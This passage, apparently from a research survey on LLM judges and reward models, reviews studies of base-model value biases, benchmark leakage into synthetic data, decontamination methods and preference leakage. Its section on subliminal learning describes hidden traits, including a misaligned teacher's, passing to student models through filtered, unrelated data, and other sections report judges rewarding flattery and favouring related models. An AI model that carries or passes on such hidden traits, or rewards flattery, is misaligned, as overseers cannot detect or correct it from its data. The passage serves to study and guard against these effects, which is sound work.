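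They then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, with two to three billion parameters, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest early in training and narrowed as the Llama version moved towards communion words and the Gemma version towards agency words. With the Skywork data, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 pairs, and the source of the pairs made little difference.

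Even that much data is not always enough. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both Llama and Gemma versions after training on 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may also preserve its values.

One-word replies are a narrow test. Accuracy benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a preference for "love" or "freedom", because nobody can say which answer is right. Two reward models can spot wrong answers equally well and still push a chatbot towards different values.

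Surface biases seem to depend more on the training data. Zhou and colleagues added an irrelevant feature and measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table compares 8-billion-parameter reward models on the nine biases that apply to them.

| Reward model | Base model family | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.1 | 11.4% |
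| Skywork-Reward, 2024 version | Llama 3.1 | 20.6% |
| RewardBench 2 team's model | Llama 3.1 | 23.3% |

The two reward models trained on the same curated data but built on different base models had the same rate, while those with the same base family but different data had rates from 11.4% to 23.3%. Training settings also differed, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the contrast with the value biases is that preference data contains many comparisons between plain and decorated answers, but few between love and freedom.

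### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning, which other researchers reported in 2025. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. A developer who read the training data, or filtered it for mentions of cats, would find nothing wrong.

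The first explanation was a shared base model. If teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's, even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait. Early experiments supported this, since the trait did not pass between models with independently chosen starting weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer does not require teacher and student to share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. A shared base still appears to make transfer easier.

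Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

The effect also depended on context. With the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies, up from 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports that the effect does not need LoRA. Its experiments used models without chat training, which may explain some of the disagreement.

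Preference labels can carry hidden traits too, although each label contains far less information than a text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a biased judge's choices between number sequences shifted the animal preferences of a student built on the same base model. The shift was clear for some animals and weak for another.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models only on a judge's scores for the students' own outputs. They detected transfer in 18 of the 46 settings they could test, mostly with small effects, and detected none when the judge and student came from different model families. But a shared family may not always be necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that hidden effects in specially selected preference data carry over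 to different student models.

More visible social biases can rise or fall depending on the training data. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary synthetic data lowered measured social bias, while data from a misaligned teacher raised it.

Neither Cho and colleagues nor the researchers who reported subliminal learning in 2025 trained judges, so the idea that a judge could pick up hidden traits from a teacher's rationales or verdicts is an inference. If a shared base model does help traits transfer, the risk would be lower for a Llama judge trained on GPT-4's outputs than for one trained on another Llama model's outputs. The experiments with preference labels and scores concern a later step, in which a judge passes its own traits to the models it helps train.

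### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The most common fix is to add training pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge favors. OffsetBias, described earlier, is an influential example. Park and colleagues assumed that judges' biases come from pretraining and instruction-tuning data, and that counterexamples in the judge's own training data could offset them.

The OffsetBias researchers first collected mistakes from six existing judges and sorted them into types. Besides length bias, these included a preference for specific details such as figures and citations. When a user asked for a summary but forgot to include the text, judges also tended to prefer an invented summary to a reply asking for the missing text. The researchers wrote 80 test cases covering six types, and training on the OffsetBias pairs substantially improved a judge's accuracy on them. Length began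 to mislead a judge mainly when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one.

Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but could not get the difficulty right, so they asked for particular kinds of error instead. The resulting pairs made judges more careful in general but did not target each bias separately.

The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study still preferred jargon and vague answers, even though their Skywork training data already included the OffsetBias pairs. The researchers therefore made more specific counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the worse answer. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

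Training the reward models on new pairs that always placed the feature in the worse answer cut their average conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed their RewardBench scores. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so the new pairs pushed them away from features they had not been overrating.

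Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers that contained a subtle error and also displayed a chosen bias, such as a confident tone or an appeal to authority. Park and colleagues had found this difficult with an older model. For biases that lie outside the answers, such as a claim that most people prefer one of them, Zhou and colleagues changed the judge's prompt instead. They then had GPT-4o check that the original answer was still better, and removed the 11.9% of new examples that failed. A model from another family agreed with GPT-4o's checks 83.7% of the time.

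The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three rows use the same training loss, so they isolate the effect of the data. The last row uses a loss that compares the good answer with several bad ones at once.

| Training data | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
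| With OffsetBias | 29.6% | 77.4% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| With bias-targeted answers | 14.4% | 75.9% | 77.7% | 63.1% |
| With bias-targeted answers, new loss | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |

Bias-targeted answers reduced the share of overturned verdicts far more than OffsetBias did. The share also fell for a generative judge built on the same model, from 26.9% without training to 20.7% with reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs, and to 10.8% when the researchers included bias-targeted examples.

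The test favours the new method, because Zhou and colleagues used the same list of 12 biases to build the benchmark and the training data. The retrained reward models may also have overcorrected. They did better on the altered pairs than on the originals, whereas a judge that ignored irrelevant features would do equally well on both. In most of the altered pairs, as in the training data, the worse answer has the added feature, so the models may have learned to penalise that feature. They could then reject a good answer because it cites a source.

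Some evidence suggests that the problem is not severe. On RM-Bench, where the more elaborate answer is right as often as it is wrong, the new data raised the score from 69.8% to 71.2% with the same loss. A more direct check would be to add each feature to the better answer and see whether the judge still chose it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that judges fine-tuned on verdicts and rationales were often more biased than general models. Added features overturned 42.4% of correct verdicts by the smaller version of Prometheus 2 and 38.5% of those by Auto-J, compared with 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They suggest that fine-tuning may lead judges to rely on surface features, but Claude is also a much stronger model than the ones these judges were built on. Fine-tuning does not always make a judge more biased, either. Selene, a newer judge built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had 23.9%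 of its correct verdicts overturned, compared with 31.6% for the Llama model without judge training.

### Correcting a reward model after training

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove biases from finished reward models without retraining them. They worked on the internal representation that a reward model converts into a score, which is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged the lists for answers with a feature, such as wordiness, and subtracted the average for answers without it. After scaling to a length of 1, this gives a direction, p, that stands for the feature. They then removed that direction from each new answer's representation before the reward model calculated its score:

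corrected h = h − α (p · h) p

The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 removes the feature's direction completely. For example, suppose h is (2, 1) and p is (0.6, 0.8). Then p · h is 2, and with α = 1 the corrected representation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with p is zero, so the representation has no component left along the feature's direction.

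One test of length bias used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one stretched to nearly 480 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. An older reward model favoured the long correct answer. Several newer ones favoured the short one and sometimes even preferred the wrong answer to the long correct one, apparently because their developers had worked to remove the usual preference for length.

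The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was one of these newer models. On Zhou and colleagues' more general pairs, lengthening the worse answer and shortening the better one still overturned 15.5% of its correct verdicts. The same reward model can therefore penalise length in mathematics and wrongly favour it elsewhere, so a uniform length penalty is a poor remedy. In the mathematics test, removing the length direction narrowed the gap for both the older and the newer models.

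The method also reduced the reward models' bias against answers that express uncertainty. Before the correction, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterwards they penalised such phrases less, and they still preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly. In multiple-choice tests, the correction reduced the effect of an answer's position for three of the five models. J1's developers addressed position bias during training by rewarding verdicts that were right in both orders of the answers.

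The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% with all three applied. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the length correction raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%.

However, too strong a correction can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred high stated confidence for correct answers and low stated confidence for wrong ones. A full correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the correction left the second model's correlation at its original level.

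Flattery was harder to remove this way. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user message suggesting a wrong answer. The five reward models then favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement lowered this rate, but it also made the reward models less likely to favor users' correct answers, or caused other losses. Agreement with the user is often a sign of a good answer, so the same direction carries both the bias and useful information. Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as hard to remove.

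## Benchmark questions that leak into synthetic training data

A benchmark score is meant to measure how well a judge handles cases it did not train on. Synthetic data can undermine this even if the developer copies nothing from the benchmark, because the model that generates the training prompts may have trained on the test questions and may reproduce them. Preference leakage is a separate problem, since it can occur even when the training data and the benchmark share no questions.

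### How a generator reproduces test questions

Magpie, the source of most of the first Skywork dataset, gave Llama models only the special marker that opens the user's turn in chat training data. With no question to answer, a model writes the kind of message that followed the marker in training, and then answers it. Most of these messages are new, but language models memorise some of their training text, so a few may repeat a training prompt almost word for word.

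A test question can reach the generator in two ways. The generator may have trained on the benchmark itself, which anyone can download, or its training data may share an older source with the benchmark. RewardBench takes many of its items from other collections, such as LLMBar, and some of those collections contain prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions that many developers use for training. A model trained on Alpaca could therefore reproduce a RewardBench prompt without having trained on RewardBench.

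### The RewardBench case

While Liu and colleagues were preparing their 2024 report on the first Skywork reward models, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, the part of Magpie generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on these prompts, but nobody has shown that it was.

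Liu and colleagues then ran the RewardBench team's detection script, which looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words that a training prompt shares with a test prompt. They also ran it on two other widely used preference datasets, Nectar and Preference 700K, a mixture of 700,000 pairs.

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
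| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The first Skywork dataset contained prompts matching about 23% of RewardBench's 2,985 cases. Liu and colleagues removed every matching pair that came from Magpie Ultra, about 18% of the pairs they had selected from that source. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 test prompts still had a match elsewhere in the data. They consider the remaining matches scattered and probably harmless.

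They then retrained both reward models on the cleaned data.

| RewardBench section | 8B, before | 8B, after | 27B, before | 27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |

Both overall scores rose after cleaning, although they should have fallen if leaked questions had inflated them. The smaller model scored lower only in Chat and the larger one only in Chat Hard, where its score fell by 1.5 points, or about seven pairs. Removing the other matching pairs made almost no further difference.

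One explanation is that a matching prompt is only part of a RewardBench item, which also includes two answers and a label. For the matching Magpie prompts, Llama wrote new answers and the reward model ArmoRM chose between them, so the test's answers and label may not have appeared in the training data. Training on such a pair teaches a model ArmoRM's preference between two Llama answers, which may not help with the test pair and could even hurt. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. However, they saw no obvious difference between the matching prompts and the others, and they did not examine the answers closely enough to settle the question.

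Many of the matches may also be accidental. The first dataset had about eight matching training prompts for every matched test prompt. A few common phrases could produce that pattern, but so could a generator that repeats itself.

Chance alone may explain the gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points, since a score of 93% on 2,985 cases has a standard error of about half a point. The training procedure may also have changed slightly, because the researchers used a small validation set to decide when to stop the new runs.

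Results on other tests fit this reading. In their 2025 follow-up, Liu and colleagues report scores for both versions on six more benchmarks. After cleaning, the larger model's average rose from 66.6 to 67.4, while the smaller model's fell from 66.4 to 65.1 and its RM-Bench score dropped from 71.8 to 64.7. Removing 6% of the training pairs evidently moved scores in both directions, and by more than it changed them on RewardBench. The number of matches also doesn't predict the score. Preference 700K had the most matches, but reward models trained on it scored well below the Skywork models on RewardBench.

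This experiment makes it unlikely that the leak inflated scores by much, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Suppose a reward model would normally get 93% of the matched items right, and the leak raised that to 100%. Its overall score would rise by about 1.6 points, more than the 1.1 points that separated the larger Skywork model from its nearest rival on the leaderboard. A sharper test would compare accuracy on the 673 matched items with accuracy on the rest, before and after cleaning, because any effect of the leak should show up only on the matched items.

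Leaked questions probably matter more in tests of correctness. PPE takes its correctness questions from public benchmarks such as MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and JudgeBench also uses MMLU-Pro. If a judge or its base model has memorised the solution to one of these questions, it can pick the right answer without checking any reasoning, even if it has not seen the two answers in the test before.

### Matching word sequences

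Most decontamination, the removal of test material from training data, starts with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For example, the invented test prompt "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision at work" has 13 words. It contains seven 7-grams, the first of which is "Describe a time when you had to", and one 13-gram, the whole sentence. The table compares this prompt with four possible training prompts, ignoring punctuation.

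| Training prompt | Shared 7-grams | Shared 13-grams | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision at work, in under 100 words. | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Describe a time when you had to make a tough decision at work. | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Describe a time when you had to share a bedroom. | 1 | 0 | No |
| Tell me about a hard choice you faced in your job. | 0 | 0 | Yes |

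A filter that removes any prompt that shares a 7-gram with a benchmark question catches the first two but also removes the harmless question about a bedroom. Requiring a shared 13-gram keeps the bedroom question but misses the version with one changed word, and neither filter catches the paraphrase.

Liu and colleagues removed any example from their 2025 dataset that shared a 13-gram with the first message of a prompt in one of their test sets. Even with a sequence this long, inspection showed that about 23% of the flagged examples were false positives, such as common phrases. The looser script used in the RewardBench case probably produced a higher share of false positives, so the 5,402 matches may overstate the real overlap.

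They later ran a wider check, looking for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and in both answers. A language model, Qwen3-235B, reviewed the new matches and judged that none was real contamination. This is good evidence that few near-copies remained, but the check could have missed paraphrases and translations, because the model reviewed only examples that shared a word sequence with a test item.

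### Catching paraphrases and translations

NVIDIA describes a broader method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two general-purpose models. The company checked the models' post-training data, which includes many synthetic examples, against 30 benchmarks. It combined two fast measures of similarity with a slower check by a language model.

The first measure is the share of a test question's n-grams that also occur in the training example. The "tough decision" prompt above contains two of the test question's six 8-grams, an overlap of 0.33. The second measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It splits both texts into overlapping chunks and takes the highest similarity between a chunk from one and a chunk from the other. It can therefore detect a paraphrase with no shared phrases, but similar style can also raise the score.

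For each test question, the pipeline shortlists roughly the 20 most similar training examples, then drops from the shortlist those that score low on both measures. Claude Opus 4.6 classifies each remaining pair by whether the training example copies or paraphrases the question, reveals the answer, shows the same solution method, or merely shares a topic or style. It also rates how unfair an advantage the example would give, from 0 to 4. NVIDIA removed contaminated examples rated 3 or higher.

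To measure how much the pipeline catches, the researchers took questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and altered them in 13 ways. They mixed the altered versions with unrelated questions from similar benchmarks. N-grams alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, and embeddings alone found about half. The language model found 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and it wrongly flagged only one of the 12,763 unrelated questions. The table shows the share of altered questions that at least one of the three signals found.

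| Change to the test question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The lowest figures are partly an artefact, because it is often impossible to identify the original from the most heavily altered questions. But the test covers only the changes the researchers thought to make.

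In the real data, the pipeline removed only 20,671 examples, 0.09% of the total, but they matched 6% of the test questions, including a quarter of those in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Some of these problems had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. An n-gram filter would almost certainly miss these altered versions.

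None of the 30 benchmarks tests judges, but several, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, supply questions to benchmarks that do. The method compares only the problem statements, so in a judge's training data it would miss a test's answer pair that appeared under a reworded prompt. Liu and colleagues' wider check covered the answers, but it detected only shared words. A developer of judges could catch such pairs by applying all three signals to the prompt and both answers.

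### Choosing data and models by benchmark score

A benchmark can also influence a judge without any of its questions entering the training data. A developer who trains many versions and keeps the one with the best score favours versions that happen to suit that test.

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all of equal quality, and their benchmark scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 0.8 points above its true level. With 100 versions, the excess is about 1.3 points. Decontamination scripts cannot detect this excess, because it comes from selecting the highest score and leaves no benchmark questions in the training data.

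Margins in this field are often that small. When Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by RewardBench score, the top three scored 93.8, 93.7 and 93.6. J1's developers also used RewardBench to choose which version to report.

Selection also happens across the field. By mid-2025, the RewardBench leaderboard listed 166 reward models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. When developers start from whatever currently leads the leaderboard, the benchmark shapes their data even if each tests only one version.

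Leaks can also combine with selection to produce a worse final model, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* points out. For example, one checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) might answer 70% of new questions correctly, while a later one answers only 69% but has memorised the 6% of the test that leaked into its training data. The later checkpoint would score 70.9% on the benchmark and the earlier one 70%, so the developer would keep the weaker model.

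### High RewardBench scores and newer tests

If selection and similar effects account for much of the progress on RewardBench, gains there should carry over poorly to other tests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that RewardBench scores correlated overall with scores on newer benchmarks. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks could rise, fall or stay about the same.

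The table shows some of the paper's results. The second column gives the average across RewardBench 2, both parts of PPE, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 63.5 |
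| Skywork-Reward, 27B, cleaned | 94.3 | 67.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores almost 14 points higher than RM-Mistral-7B on RewardBench but lower on the other tests. The much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on the later curated data, scores nine points lower than the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on RewardBench but higher on the other tests. INF-ORM has the highest score in both columns, but it is by far the largest model in the table.

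Weak transfer can have causes other than leaked test questions. Few items separate the top RewardBench scores, and the difference between 93% and 95% is about 60 items. RewardBench also acknowledges that some of its reasoning items may contain spurious cues, which a reward model could learn to exploit. Training data can also resemble the test in form without sharing its questions, as the OffsetBias pairs resemble those in Chat Hard. Cleaning the Skywork data did not lower the scores of models trained on it, so resemblance and selection seem more likely causes than leaked prompts, at least for that family of models.

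### What RewardBench 2 changed

Earlier benchmarks for judges mostly reused prompts from existing tests, which made overlap with training data likely. Most of RewardBench 2's prompts were unreleased, so older generators are unlikely to have memorised them. Liu and colleagues report that existing reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and that its scores better predict how useful a reward model will be in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

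The new format alone could account for most of the 20-point drop, because most cases now have three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model that scores the correct answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The drop is therefore not a measure of earlier contamination.

Leaked prompts probably do not explain why the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat FsfairX-LLaMA3, which was trained on Preference 700K, on the original RewardBench. If they did, the lead should have shrunk on RewardBench 2, where most of the prompts were new, but it was at least as large. The lead did not extend to other benchmarks, so the Skywork training data probably suited the kinds of comparison that both versions of RewardBench make.

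RewardBench 2 is also becoming saturated. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a judge from a general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without training it on preference pairs. The judge scores answers against a rubric written for each prompt, uses code to check explicit requirements such as length, and adds an overall rating. On RewardBench 2, the general model scored 80.0 by itself and 85.1 with this method, just above the 84.1 of the best Skywork model in the comparison. A judge built this way cannot pick up test questions from preference data, but its base model could still have seen them in its own training. RewardBench 2's prompts have been public since 2025, so newer generators may have trained on them.

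## Judges that favour models related to them

A judge can inflate a model's score even when no test question has leaked. Suppose a developer trains a small chatbot on answers written by GPT-4o, then has GPT-4o compare the chatbot with a rival. The chatbot has learned some of GPT-4o's writing style, which GPT-4o may favour. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

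### Generator, student and judge

In preference leakage, a generator writes training data, a student learns from it, and a judge, because it is related to the generator, scores the student's answers higher than an unrelated judge of equal ability would. Li and colleagues describe three ways a judge can be related to the generator.

| Relation | What it means |
|---|---|
| Same model | One model writes the data and judges the student |
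| Inheritance | Either the generator or the judge started from the other's weights or learned from its outputs |
| Same family | The generator and judge are versions or sizes of one model line, such as GPT |

Many of the judges described so far fall under inheritance because they were trained on a generator's data. Prometheus, for example, was trained on data from GPT-4. If a developer trains a chatbot on GPT-4's answers and evaluates it with Prometheus to save money, GPT-4's preferences may have shaped both models. Prometheus is not independent of GPT-4 even when the developer runs it on their own machines.

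Preference leakage resembles self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants, and family bias, the same tendency towards answers from other models in its family. In preference leakage, however, the judge can favour a student from a different family. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers is related to GPT-4o only through its training data, which developers often keep secret.

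### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer all of them. They then fine-tuned three copies of Mistral-7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions of both models without instruction tuning, to limit the influence of any other model's answers.

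The students answered the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0. The three generators then served as judges and compared the answers of students built on the same base model.

The preference leakage score measures how much each student gains when its own generator is the judge. For a student trained on data from generator A and judged by models A and B, the gain is:

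gain = (win rate under judge A − average win rate under A and B) / average win rate under A and B

The score for a pair of students is the average of their two gains. Student A might, for example, beat student B in 60% of comparisons under judge A but only 45% under judge B.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average | Gain under own generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A wins | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 7.5 / 52.5 = 14.3% |
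| Student B wins | 40% | 55% | 47.5% | 7.5 / 47.5 = 15.8% |

The score is about 15%. When two students are evenly matched, as here, the score roughly equals the change in win rate between the two judges, in percentage points. The same change gives a higher score when one student is much stronger. If student A won 80% of comparisons on average and the win rate changed by 15 points, the score would be 23%.

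Both judges see the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students should affect both verdicts and mostly cancel out in the score. However, the score cannot show which judge is biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the human majority, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

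### How large the effect is

The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini, which fits the human comparison. Testing only GPT-4o and Llama would have produced scores near zero. Such scores do not prove both judges are fair, because two judges with similar preferences could favour the same student by the same amount.

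The researchers ran most of their further experiments only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They first varied the relation between judge and generator.

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
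| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had been trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for a new Mistral student. Most of the effect remained after this extra step. The drop to 2.8% with an older series may partly reflect weaker judges, whose errors can obscure a preference.

These tests cover inheritance in only one direction, from judge to generator. Li and colleagues did not test a judge trained on the generator's data, although their definition includes it, so the figures of 19% and 22% do not directly apply to a judge such as Prometheus. Such a judge may only partly share its teacher's preferences, since the models that Huang and colleagues trained on Prometheus's data matched GPT-4's scores only loosely. But a narrowly trained judge may also rely more on surface features, which could strengthen its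 bias towards related models.

The score also varied with how the student learned from the generator. It was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% after DPO, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues attribute the low DPO figure to the training method. But the DPO students first learned from human-written answers, and the generator only chose between pairs of sampled answers. These students had much less of the generator's own writing to imitate, which may explain the difference equally well.

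The DPO test also most closely matches a common practice, in which a developer trains a chatbot on a judge's preferences and then evaluates the chatbot with the same judge. The result suggests that preference labels cause less leakage than copied text, at least after one round of training.

Diluting the synthetic data with human-written answers or answers from other models reduced the effect but did not remove it. Li and colleagues tested mixtures in which the generator's data made up 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the total. The bias score rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which the data was safe.

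Among Llama and Qwen students of several sizes, the smallest had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. Ordinary benchmark contamination usually affects larger models more, because they memorise more.

Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing questions, which allow many good answers. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the reported results contradict it.

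Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Vicuna's developers trained it on outputs from GPT models. Three models are too few to rule out other causes, such as answer length.

### Style as the carrier

Judges seem to favour their students' answers without recognising whose they are. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. Yet BERT, a small text classifier, learned to identify from a student's answers which of the three generators had supplied the student's training data. Its accuracy was 82.4%, where guessing would give 33%. The answers therefore contain clear traces of the generator, and a judge may respond to these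 traces without being able to identify their source.

To find out which traces matter, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers before they were judged. One rewrite changed the style, such as tone and sentence rhythm, another changed the format, and a third changed the wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
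|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style changed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format changed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Changing the style or format of the answers cut the leakage score by almost half for the GPT and Gemini pair and by about a fifth for the Llama and Gemini pair. The effects of style and content are hard to separate, because a model that rewrites the tone of an answer will also change some words. The remaining leakage may come from content, or from traces of style that the rewriting missed.

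Judges may favour related models because they find their text familiar. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family bias in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models by measuring how well each judge could predict the words of an answer. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token when the answer came from its own family. Accounting for this difference reduced the statistical link between shared family and favourable verdicts by 61%. This correlation does not establish that familiarity causes the bias, because text that a judge finds predictable may also be better in ways the researchers did not measure.

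Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten models select story elements instead of writing stories. Each model chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. A simple classifier could still identify a selection's source 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

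Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But almost every judge gave good selections high scores, and some judges were more generous than others. After correcting for both, and leaving out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, the advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, indistinguishable from zero. On originality, judges scored their own selections 0.13 points lower. The null result depends partly on leaving out those two judges, since the same calculation with all ten gave an advantage of 0.18 points. However, there was also no significant self-preference in a more flexible statistical model that included all ten.

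The result fits the idea that writing style carries much of the bias, but choosing story elements is far from most judging tasks.

### When better answers look like bias

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer, so it mixes bias with ability. Measures of family bias have the same problem, as two families in Awuni and colleagues' study show. Judges in that study compared answers from different families and never saw their own.

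| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| This family's win rate under its own judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Other families' average win rate under the same judge | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| This family's win rate under the other judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |

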